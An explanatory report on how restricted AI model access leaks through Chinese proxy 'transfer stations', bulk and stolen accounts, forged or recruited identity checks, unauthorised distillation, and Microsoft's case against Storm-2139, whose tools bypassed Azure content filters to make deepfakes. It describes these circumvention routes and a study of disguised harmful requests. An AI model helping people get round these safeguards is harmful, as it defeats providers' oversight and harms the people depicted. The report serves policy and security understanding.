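# How restricted AI capabilities leak through resellers, proxies and distillation

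## Who is kept out of the strongest models, and how access leaks

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest AI models on servers that they or their cloud partners control, and sell access over the internet, but not to everyone. Anthropic turns away customers in China, yet its Claude models are still popular with Chinese developers. The companies that run the models, and more recently US security agencies, have published reports on how people get around such restrictions by using resold and stolen accounts, by working through companies that conceal their owners, and by training rival models on the restricted models' answers.

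In the simplest case, a programmer in Shanghai wants Claude to find a bug in some code. The programmer's software sends the code to a server in Singapore, whose operator has a Claude account. The server forwards the request under that account, so Anthropic sees a paying customer in Singapore. The server then sends Claude's answer back to Shanghai, and the programmer pays the operator in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

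The software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests to a model and receive its answers. Providers, the companies that run models and sell access to them, charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. The server in Singapore is a proxy, which passes on other people's requests as if they were its own. Chinese developers call this kind of proxy a transfer station. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian found transfer stations selling Claude in 2026 for as little as a tenth of the official price.

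Proxies can be legitimate. OpenRouter, a US service, forwards requests to many companies' models under open commercial agreements, so that programmers need not connect to each one separately. Operators build transfer stations, by contrast, to get around a provider's restrictions. The provider may struggle to tell who is behind a request sent through either kind of service. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that a Chinese company's request sent through OpenRouter looks like any other OpenRouter request.

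### What is restricted, and by whom

The broadest rule restricts access by country. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in September 2025 that companies from countries including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran cannot buy Anthropic's services. *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) notes that OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT or its other products in China either.

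Anthropic tightened its rules that month and now refuses any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the subsidiary itself operates. Its main reason, given in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), was that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the people inside those companies would prefer. It also mentioned a commercial concern, that such companies might use Claude to improve competing models.

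Providers offer some models only to users they have picked. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to chosen organisations so that they could secure their own software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Anthropic later extended the programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Companies outside the programme are excluded whether they are American or Chinese.

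Providers also withhold some answers from all ordinary users. They train their models to decline certain requests and monitor traffic for others. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the development of biological weapons and malicious cyber activity as examples of what the company's systems are meant to prevent. A restricted capability, then, is anything a model can do that its provider or a government withholds from certain users, places or purposes. Several of these restrictions can apply to the same capability, such as finding software flaws.

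An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer or destination. Nobody may export controlled items to the foreign parties on the US Commerce Department's Entity List without one. A Chinese company on the list will have trouble buying advanced American chips, but it is less clear whether it may send prompts to an American model. When CNAS published its study at the start of June 2026, the department did not count the use of a model through an API as a controlled item, so a listing might not by itself have stopped an American provider from answering the company's requests. The main barrier was the provider's own terms of service.

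China is also drawing up restrictions. In October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports, citing an account affiliated with Chinese state television, that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The controls would apply when a company transferred the technology itself or installed it on servers abroad. On this account, they would restrict the export of copies, which a company cannot take back, but not services that it can later cut off.

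### Which rules depend on knowing the customer

Rules by country, owner and invitation all fail if the provider is wrong about who the customer is. Providers therefore run know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity and sometimes who owns the customer's company. Anthropic asks for a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address. Since April 2026 it has also asked some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which Qian describes as a first among the major consumer AI platforms. Certain uses or warning signs trigger the ID check, and most customers never encounter it.

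A refusal that the provider has trained into the model depends on what the request contains. A proxy cannot hide that, because the model has to receive the text to answer it. A programmer in Shanghai who asks for help with a nerve agent through a proxy should get the same refusal as a user in Ohio.

Providers back up refusals by watching for suspicious patterns and suspending accounts, but both measures depend on recognising the same person again. When someone uses a transfer station, the provider sees the station's address, not the customer's. According to Qian, the station's operators can have a replacement running within hours of a ban. It is also not always clear which company should be watching. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud sends the request to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it.

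Stricter checks make access harder for paying customers elsewhere as well as for the Shanghai programmer. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee in April 2026 that many measures against misuse would also flag legitimate activity. She said providers have to trade prevention against easy access to their products (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

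### Three routes around the restrictions

Export-control officials call it diversion when a controlled good or service passes to someone who is not allowed to have it, usually through an intermediary. With AI models, this happens through resellers, proxies and distillation.

The programmer in Shanghai takes the most common route and uses somebody else's account. Operators of transfer stations pool many accounts and spread their customers' requests among them. Markovic (2026) reported in September, in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, that the security company Team Cymru had identified more than 80,000 servers doing this kind of work. That figure doesn't measure how many spies or rival laboratories use the servers. Qian found students, professors, tech workers and hobbyists among the customers. Team Cymru's researchers could not read the requests, so they could not confirm that anyone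 was using the servers to copy a model.

Accounts in the pool may be bought, shared or stolen. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Customers used the service to make deepfake images of people without their consent. When credentials are stolen, as they were here, the rightful account holder is also a victim.

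A company can also open an account itself without disclosing who owns it. Anthropic said in 2025 that companies from restricted regions were reaching its models through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. This is harder to catch at sign-up than a false name, because the subsidiary's documents, its office in a permitted country and its payment card may all be genuine. It is disqualified by owners further up the chain of shareholders, and checking a selfie against a passport doesn't reveal them.

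The remaining route is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on the answers. The technique is old and mostly respectable. Google makes its light Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research, which providers largely tolerate as long as nobody builds a competitor. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms or access rules. US officials call this adversarial distillation, and Anthropic says three Chinese companies did it with over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer.

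Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building a model, mainly by supplying training data. Toner told the senators that it cannot obtain the teacher model's weights, or parameters, the very large file of numbers that makes up the model. In a White House memorandum of April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of distilling on an industrial scale. But he conceded, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

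Unauthorised distillation usually starts with one of the other two routes, because anyone who wants millions of answers from a model whose developer will not sell to them must first get accounts. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* and said their traffic ran through ordinary APIs, cloud companies, services that aggregate many models, transfer stations and premium subscriptions shared among teams. Transfer stations may also supply data for distillation without their customers intending it. An operator can store every request and answer that passes through, and some Chinese developers say operators sell these logs as training data. Qian could not verify how widely that happens. If it does, the Shanghai programmer's debugging session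 could be used to train a student model.

### Why a student model is a different problem from an account

Because the provider still runs the service, it can cut off access through an account by closing it. The customer may find another account within the day, but each new request needs a working one and gives the provider another chance to notice, refuse or investigate. The owner of stolen credentials can also cut off access by cancelling them.

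A student model does not need the teacher once training is over, so it will work just as well even if the provider bans every account used for the distillation. If its developer publishes it as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, even the developer cannot withdraw it. Other companies can also distil from the student without any American provider being able to see them do it, a possibility that CNAS raises for the Chinese industry in particular.

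A student model captures part of what its teacher could do at the time, so its developer has to query the provider again when a better teacher appears. Blocking accounts can therefore slow the development of the next student, but it doesn't affect one that has already been trained. To limit distillation, a provider has to detect it while the queries are still arriving, whereas a provider that finds a resold account after six months can still cut off further use.

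### Two harms, and separate evidence for each

Officials and companies give two reasons for caring about any of this, and often give them in the same breath.

One concern is the loss of a lead. The argument is that distillation lets a competitor acquire in months what took the original developer years and a great deal of money. Distillation also weakens the effect of US limits on chip exports. The lead may be commercial or national. An article in Just Security bases the case for government action on keeping American capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, which is a separate aim from protecting Anthropic's sales.

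Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the lead over Chinese developers. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in September 2026 that it forms the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale reflects the companies' effort and is weak evidence of how much they gained. In April, Toner had judged the size of the benefit unclear from public information, and thought distillation unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. A more recent article, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), attributes delays to Chinese flagship models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, to tighter blocks on distillation and to new US rules on overseas data centres. Because both measures arrived together, the delays don't show how much each contributed.

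The other harm is the loss of safeguards. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the protections against uses such as bioweapons development, so that dangerous abilities spread without them. This prediction is reasonable, since a developer who collects answers about coding has no particular need to collect refusals too, but Anthropic's announcement gives no test results for it. Kratsios made a stronger charge, reported in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols. His charge also covered guardrails meant to keep a model's outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and a model could lose those while still refusing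 to help with a pathogen.

Distillation can erode a developer's commercial lead and can spread dangerous capabilities, but evidence of one harm is not evidence of the other. A student model that scores close to its teacher on programming tests has narrowed the lead, but its score doesn't show whether it would explain how to culture anthrax. Testing that requires putting the same dangerous requests to both models and comparing the answers. A weak student that answers every dangerous question would be a safety problem but not a commercial threat.

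Resold access separates misusing a model from building a rival to it even further. The people who bought stolen Azure credentials and made deepfakes did only the first. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists distillation among the uses of such services, alongside writing malicious commands and phishing messages. Those misusers are still using the provider's own model, with its trained refusals in place, but the provider can no longer trace them or keep them out.

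## The Chinese market for resold access

The programmer in Shanghai deals only with the transfer station. Other businesses register the station's accounts, find ways to pay for them and get them past identity checks, and still others resell the station's access. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, traced this supply chain in May 2026 from developers' public discussions, desk research and informal conversations. Operators traded largely in the open on GitHub, Taobao, Twitter and Telegram, and community lists ranked the better-known stations by current price and uptime.

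### From account merchants to developers

The chain starts with account merchants, who register Claude accounts in bulk or acquire them from other people. SMS verification platforms sell them the foreign phone numbers they need at sign-up. Card merchants supply virtual payment cards designed to pass American and European billing checks, according to Lenhard's *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026). A few technical specialists study Anthropic's software to tell the others when its detection has changed. Lenhard writes for a company, Vectoral, and draws mostly on price-comparison sites and a Chinese forum where operators discuss their methods.

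Anthropic's photo-ID checks have created work for identity suppliers as well. Some use AI to forge documents and faces. Others, Qian writes, travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit real people to complete the verification, though her evidence for this is informal conversations and desk research. A better-documented precedent involves Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to give them a digital identity. Merchants collected scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30 each. Someone recruited to verify a Claude account may later find that their face has also been used to open a fraudulent bank account.

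Next, an account pool operator combines dozens or hundreds of accounts behind a single connection, tracks how much use each has left, and moves traffic to other accounts when a provider flags one. The transfer station adds customer services such as a Chinese-language website, invoices and a WeChat group for complaints. Many operators run both, and Lenhard found forum users treating "pool" and "transfer station" as the same thing.

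Some resold access comes from products built on AI developers' models rather than from the developers' own services. Much of the forum's activity concerned access extracted from consumer products such as the coding tool Kiro. An operator can also send its customers' requests through another company's support chatbot if that company has not limited what the chatbot will answer. In these cases the model's developer sees traffic from a legitimate business customer, which pays for the usage.

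The buyers Qian lists are individual programmers, companies that route their internal work through a transfer station, developers who build the access into their own apps, and secondary resellers who buy wholesale and repackage it for individual customers on Taobao. People who use the developers' apps may not know that they rely on a transfer station.

### Why the chain is hard to close

Almost nobody runs the whole chain. Most participants make their money from one or two links, which is unsurprising because recruiting strangers for identity checks has little in common with keeping a server online. Operators also have a legal reason to stay small. Chinese rules require AI services to register with the government and pass a security assessment. Most stations do neither and go unpunished, but Qian found that the risk of punishment grows as the business does.

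The sponsor list of sub2api, a free program for operating a transfer station, is independent evidence of this division of labour. Most of the relays that Team Cymru found run sub2api or its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. Markovic reports that sub2api's GitHub page lists 26 commercial sponsors. These are separate firms that advertise to each other's customers. Fifteen sell access to models through relays, seven sell residential proxies, which disguise traffic as coming from ordinary household connections, and two sell accounts for AI services. One runs a delivery network built for relay traffic, and one resells image and video generation.

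When Anthropic bans a station's accounts, the operator buys more from the merchants. If the station disappears, the merchants and pools still have their stock, and its customers can choose another station from the price lists. Only a shortage of something that many stations share, such as phone numbers, payment cards or verified identities, would raise costs across the market. Such a shortage would be hard to create because criminals also use the merchants' goods for phishing, loan fraud and card scams, and would keep buying them without Claude.

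One developer, known as Wei-Shaw, publishes both sub2api and its predecessor, which together ran on more than 99 percent of the relays in Team Cymru's first count. Removing the original sub2api project from GitHub would achieve little, because other users have already made over 8,000 copies of it there. Operators could also switch to one-api or new-api, older open-source programs that ordinary companies install to share their own accounts among staff. Almost every relay that Lenhard examined used one of these two programs. A provider also could not stop the relays by blocking a few hosting companies, because Team Cymru found its first group of relays on 457 networks, and no host accounted for more than about 11 percent of the relays.

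### How access can cost a tenth of the list price

Qian found that stations usually charge one yuan for use that would cost a dollar at Anthropic's official price. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is about 14 cents, an 86 percent discount. She puts usual prices at 70 to 90 percent below list, with some even lower.

Resellers get cheap access in several ways that involve no theft, although they break the provider's terms. Some merchants register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives each new account. Other suppliers resell account holders' unused allowances, or buy at corporate and education discounts and sell to people who would not qualify.

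Flat-rate subscriptions probably matter more. Anthropic's Max plan costs $200 a month, but a heavy user gets far more than $200 worth of tokens at pay-per-use prices. Anthropic can afford this if most subscribers use less than they could. A station divides one plan among several customers, each with an hourly allowance, so that little goes unused. If the operator charges one yuan per dollar of use at list prices, it recovers the cost of the plan once customers have used about $1,400 worth. Team Cymru's scan supports this explanation, because 9,456 of the first 10,867 relays ran sub2api, which can convert subscriptions into API access.

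Some offers are too cheap for that arithmetic to explain. Lenhard found a package on one operator's price-comparison site that sold the equivalent of $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $61. The customer pays less than two cents for each dollar of list-price use, a discount of 98 percent. The article describes this as $0.13 of usage for each $1 spent, which must be a mistake because it would make the relay almost eight times as expensive as Anthropic. The 0.13 is the price in yuan for each dollar of use. The discount agrees with Lenhard's figures for 49 relays, among which the cheapest had a median discount of 97.8 percent and the tenth cheapest 94.1 percent.

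To break even at that price on shared subscriptions, a station would have to get about $11,000 of list-price use from each $200 plan every month. To supply the package from free credit instead, it would need 667 new accounts. An operator who sells this cheaply is more likely to be avoiding payment, delivering less than promised, or making money from something else.

Some operators avoid the bill by buying accounts with stolen payment cards. These accounts cost them practically nothing, and Qian could not establish what share of the supply they make up. Some abusers pay with a real card, use the tokens, and then have the bank reverse the charge. In both cases the provider may never be paid for the computing it supplied.

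A station can easily deliver less than it sold because it keeps the accounts. The one-api and new-api software deducts each request from the customer's balance at a rate the operator sets, so $3,333 of credit may not buy $3,333 of use. Customers can also lose money even when the station is honest. Providers charge very little to reread text that a model has just processed, such as a long program that a developer is editing. If the station moves the developer between accounts, the developer pays full price for the same text again. Qian could not tell from outside how much of the extra consumption was deliberate.

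### Whether customers get the model they ordered

A station can also pass the request to a cheaper model and relabel the answer. Chinese developers complain that output seems "dumbed-down", usually on difficult tasks, but they have no simple way to prove it. The best evidence is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany that compared resold access with the official services.

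The researchers began with papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024, ICLR and ACL. Of the papers with published code, 92 used commercial language models through an API, and 21 of those used a "shadow API", the researchers' term for a service that bypasses regional restrictions, sells access on its own credentials and does not disclose where it sends requests. They then searched GitHub for the same addresses and found 17 such services, used in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Four of the services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

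The researchers identified 17 proxies but tested only three, though articles on the market, including Qian's, describe the study as an audit of 17. They chose the three for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, and requested eight models from each, giving 24 combinations of service and model. They sent the same questions with the same settings to the official APIs, ran every test three times and averaged the results.

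The largest gap was on MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through the official API and about 37 percent through the three resellers. On a legal test, the same model scored at least 40 percentage points lower through each reseller than through the official API. Other results were much closer. One reseller averaged within three points of the official APIs on mathematics and science, and in one case scored slightly higher.

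The researchers also tried to identify the models directly, because a low score doesn't show which model produced the answers. They used a fingerprinting program, LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the style of the replies with that of replies from known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations matched a different model from the one ordered, and three more matched the right model only loosely. On test servers where the researchers knew the true model, the method was right 96 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the servers running the advertised model.

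Some of the mismatches look like fraud. The GPT-5 sold by two resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model, and the third reseller's GPT-4o-mini resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. But in four of the eleven mismatches, the model seemed to be larger or newer than the one the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. An operator trying to save money is unlikely to do that on purpose, so careless configuration is a likelier cause. It may explain some of the other mismatches too.

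The medical result does not prove a swap either. Zhang and colleagues found that the fingerprint of Gemini-2.5-flash matched at all three resellers, although its scores had collapsed. The three also agreed with the official answers at nearly the same rate, on about half the questions. A shared supplier or a setting that cut the model's reasoning short could produce that pattern, but the tests cannot distinguish between them. They do show that a customer who paid for Gemini-2.5-flash got something much worse at medicine.

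None of the 24 combinations involved Claude, the model that Chinese customers most want, so the audit gives no rate of misdescription for it. The audit does show that resellers misdescribe other models, and they probably misdescribe Claude too, since it is one of the most expensive.

Substitution also affects safety. Refusal training works through a proxy only if the proxy passes the request to the model that was trained to refuse. When the researchers disguised harmful requests to get past refusals, Gemini-2.5-flash gave less harmful answers through the resellers than through Google. With one reseller and one type of disguise, GPT-5-mini scored twice as high for harm as the official version, though both scores were very low. Resold access was not consistently more dangerous in these tests, but neither Google nor OpenAI could have predicted how it would behave.

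### What is known about the sale of logs

Chinese developers call the economics of a transfer station "one fish, three meals". Operators profit from the markup on cheap access, from swapped models and inflated token counts, and from logs of customers' requests and the model's answers. Several developers maintain that cheap access only serves to attract customers and that operators make their real profit on the logs, which would help to explain discounts above 90 percent.

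Operators can keep logs, since sub2api includes a feature for auditing prompts. The identity-management company Okta warns in *Free tokens for sale* that operators could leak or sell what they see. China's Ministry of State Security has said that some relays keep users' data on their servers without adequate encryption.

The logs would also be useful for training. A programmer who works with a coding agent leaves a record of a real engineering problem, the steps the model took and often a sign of whether the solution worked. A developer could train a student model directly on this record, especially if it included Claude's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before its answer. However, CNAS explains that distillation appeals to developers partly because they choose what to ask and how often, and so can target particular skills. A buyer of logs gets whatever the customers happened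 to need. If the station had been swapping models, some of the answers sold as Claude's would also come from a much weaker model.

Nobody has publicly documented a sale of logs from a transfer station to an AI developer. Qian writes that customers' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets", but earlier in the same article she says it is unverified whether operators systematically harvest and sell logs, and to whom. Her strongest evidence is datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, that contain reasoning by Claude Opus 4.6 with no clear source. The reasoning might have come from station logs, or from someone who queried Claude to build a dataset and published the results.

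Lenhard quotes three posts by an anonymous forum user, v2exgo. The user claims that intermediaries specialise in distillation and that the business is worth billions of yuan, that distillers have made millions, and that a new station attracts enormous traffic. These claims all rest on one person, who declined to name any company.

The NSA, CISA and FBI make a different accusation, that Chinese AI companies send their own distillation requests through transfer stations. A company that does this is the station's customer and picks the questions itself, so it doesn't need the station's logs. Evidence of this practice would not show that the Shanghai programmer's debugging session ends up in a training set.

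### How large the market is

The server counts come from Team Cymru, which scans the internet for machines running particular software. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays over eight days of scanning, and the total passed 80,000 as they continued. Some articles give both figures without explaining the difference. The published details about software and hosting apply to the smaller group. It is unclear how much of the increase came from new relays and how much from better searching.

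Neither figure measures the number of businesses, because one operator can run many servers and a developer worried about privacy can set up a private relay with the same free program. A count based on sub2api and its predecessor could also miss stations that run one-api or new-api. Eleven of the 17 services in the CISPA study were built on software from that family.

Traffic gives a better idea of use. Team Cymru examined 304 relays hosted with a few companies in the United States. Over eight days in late August 2026, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, sending about 14 terabytes and receiving more than 7. An address can belong to one person, an office or another reseller's server, so the number of people could be much larger than 4,000.

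Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading only 1.4. The researchers thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. It would also fit ordinary programming, since a coding agent may send whole files and a long conversation history to get back a few changed lines. Someone collecting training data would normally want long answers, so the 58 to 1 ratio of uploads to downloads is, if anything, weak evidence against distillation on those machines.

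Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, reports that Team Cymru looked more closely at 100 servers and found them relaying traffic mostly from China to large Western AI services. According to the article, traffic patterns suggested that some clusters were carrying out distillation attacks. Cimpanu also notes that companies commonly use such relays to store repeated queries and reduce their token bills.

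Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracking cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 proxy services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency. Most of it was stablecoins, whose value is tied to an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Payments from wallets that the company suspected of Chinese links rose above normal in the days after American developers released new models. Customers eager to try the new models could explain the rise, but Chainalysis says its data cannot confirm the cause. Its method also leaves out payments in yuan, which most accounts of the market describe as the usual way to pay.

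In October 2026, The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported that six of roughly 30 tenants in an ordinary office block in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, were selling access to Claude and other American models. It attributed the figure to one occupant of the building, but other outlets soon repeated the story without that attribution. One such story, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), adds that tens of thousands of such resellers reportedly exist nationwide. IANS, an Indian news agency, was summarising a South Korean newspaper that cited The Information, and its story does not explain the basis for the number.

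This evidence indicates a market with tens of thousands of relay servers and customers well beyond the AI laboratories. It includes no reliable sales figures, however, and is not enough to estimate the market's revenue or how many tokens it handles.

### Pressure on the relays in 2026

In May, Qian judged that the Chinese government was not especially motivated to stop its developers from using American models, but within weeks officials were showing more interest. On 8 June the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about relay services (Jiang 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry acknowledged that relays were convenient and cheap and that some operators were legitimate. It said the others lacked proper qualifications and might leak customers' data, sell it or send it abroad without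 authorisation. It advised developers to use authorised platforms.

Two weeks later the website of China News Service, a state news agency, carried an article headlined *AI中转站，面临整治“风暴”* (2026) ("AI transfer stations face a clean-up 'storm'"). By early August several stations had stopped offering GPT, Claude and other foreign models or had cut back their connections to them, according to *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (2026) ("CCP blocks overseas AI transfer stations; operator says police summoned him") in the Chinese edition of the Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. The article describes screenshots of a group chat in which an operator wrote that police in Hangzhou had summoned and disciplined him, and had ordered him to clear out platforms without the required business licences by a deadline. Screenshots circulating online are thin evidence for what the police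 did. But customers could see for themselves that several stations had withdrawn foreign models, which suggests that operators took the threat seriously.

China's concern about data extended to its leading AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that in September China's regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic, which had accused both developers of distillation. The reasoning resembles the ministry's warning about relays, since a Chinese company that sends its code to Claude is giving that code to an American company, even if it learns from the answers. Beijing and Anthropic both have reasons to close the relays, but Beijing's concern would be resolved if developers switched to Chinese models or more secure relays.

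In early July, Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* that Anthropic had stepped up its efforts to detect indirect access from China. In September, Team Cymru gave the affected AI providers the addresses of the relays it had found. The providers could then block the relays or look for the accounts behind them.

The market kept operating through the summer. Team Cymru recorded the 14 terabytes of uploads in late August, several weeks after the reported police action in Hangzhou. Prices do not seem to have jumped. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓* ("China's token grey market") (안, 2026), a South Korean column from early October, says in its headline that American AI sells at 10 percent of the official price, the same level that Qian found in May. A serious shortage of accounts should have raised prices, although one headline figure is only a rough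 guide when discounts vary so widely.

By November, American pressure had increased. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the US government and American AI companies as clamping down aggressively on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on, and reported a new Commerce Department rule. The article is about companies that build models, which need far more access than an individual programmer, so their hardship does not necessarily mean that ordinary customers have lost access.

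Accounts of the retail trade that month still describe it as active. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026), dated 23 November, said that resellers were advertising openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, citing an October report by The Information. The Chainalysis study published on 10 November included a screenshot of a relay from August. Both publications suggest that the trade had survived, but neither provides a count from after the latest American measures.

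As providers tightened their controls, some resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States and used them to sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud business, IANS reports. Such a contract takes more effort to get than a batch of free accounts, but it gives the reseller a large usage allowance under a company name, and providers expect business customers to send heavy traffic from many users.

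## Stolen cloud keys and the Microsoft case against Storm-2139

Someone who steals access from an existing customer avoids the provider's checks and bills, unlike a reseller who signs an enterprise agreement through a shell company. According to Microsoft, a group it calls Storm-2139 stole access in 2024 from companies using OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and sold it to others, some of whom used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Most of what is publicly known about the group comes from Microsoft, which sued its members, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true.

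### What a stolen key gives its holder

When a company's software sends a request to Azure, it normally attaches an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers that identifies the customer. Azure checks that the key is valid, but a valid key doesn't prove that the customer sent the request. Anyone who has the key can use whatever the customer has permission to use, and Azure bills the customer for it.

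Those permissions were worth stealing because Microsoft did not sell its OpenAI service to everyone. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) says that customers had to give an accurate name and location, accept rules on use and meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria. The victims had done all of this. Stricter checks at sign-up, such as a selfie or a search of company ownership, would only have confirmed that the accounts belonged to real businesses. They would not have stopped the thieves, who never signed up.

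Microsoft advised customers to use a more secure sign-in method for important systems, or else replace their keys regularly. But keys were the default for most Azure services, so a customer who kept the default settings depended on keeping one string secret.

The customer is also the first to lose money, because a stolen key draws on an account whose owner pays the bill. With a stolen payment card, the provider may go unpaid instead. Microsoft alleged that the group knowingly drained its victims' balances, partly to avoid buying tokens itself. Microsoft did not say in the complaint whether it had refunded the victims.

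### From stolen keys to deepfakes

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that customers' keys were being used to generate images that its rules prohibit, and found that the keys had been stolen. They belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft could not establish how the group had obtained all of them.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides Storm-2139 into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. A user typed a description into an application called de3u. A proxy then sent the request to Azure with a stolen key and returned the image. The Shanghai programmer's transfer station works in much the same way, except that Storm-2139 used accounts without their owners' knowledge or consent.

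Forwarding alone would have left the safeguards in place. Azure filtered both the description and the resulting image, and OpenAI had tried to stop DALL-E, its image model, from producing realistic faces of real people. Microsoft alleges that Storm-2139 designed its tools to bypass these protections as well as to supply the stolen access, so buyers were paying for a less restricted service than the keys' owners had.

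Microsoft says they made thousands of harmful images. In slides on the National Conference of State Legislatures website, it lists women, minority groups, celebrities and children among the people harmed, and says it reported abusive images and prompts to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Some users apparently just wanted free or cheap access. As far as Microsoft could tell, three of the seven still-unnamed users in the amended complaint had not made anything that broke its content rules.

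No rival laboratory appears in the case, and Microsoft did not accuse anyone of training a model on the output. Limiting the volume of requests hinders distillation but would do less against this abuse, because one image can be enough to humiliate someone, and a user who makes ten a week would stay under almost any limit.

### The civil action

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. A civil suit allowed it to seek court orders without waiting for a prosecutor to bring charges. The court issued a temporary restraining order that let Microsoft seize a website used by the group and redirect the site's traffic to its investigators, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme*. Microsoft also obtained expedited discovery, which let it demand evidence early, and had evidence preserved at places that hosted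 parts of the service.

After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, the group's members began guessing which of them Microsoft was suing. Some posted the names and photographs of the company's lawyers. Others emailed those lawyers to blame someone else. One message, which Microsoft published as a screenshot, described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes the sender as saying that the people Microsoft was already suing "don't even sell anything", unlike a rival operation that offered Azure access for over $100. The tip was anonymous and may have come from a competitor, so it is weak evidence for the number of users or the price, but it does suggest that more than one group was selling stolen access.

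The amended complaint of 27 February 2025 named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong, Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam and Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom. In December, Microsoft knew of at least three people running the service and thought they lived outside the United States. By February, it had used discovery to identify six, including one in Illinois. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against that person to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again. It had also traced a member to Florida and said it was preparing referrals to American and foreign police.

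Microsoft made seven legal claims. The most direct was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, for using Azure's computers without authorisation. Two others were under copyright law, which forbids people to bypass the technical locks on protected software or to supply tools for doing so. For each copyright claim, Microsoft sought damages of $200 to $2,500 per act as an alternative to its actual losses, and it counted at least 2,500 acts. At that count, the damages would be between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

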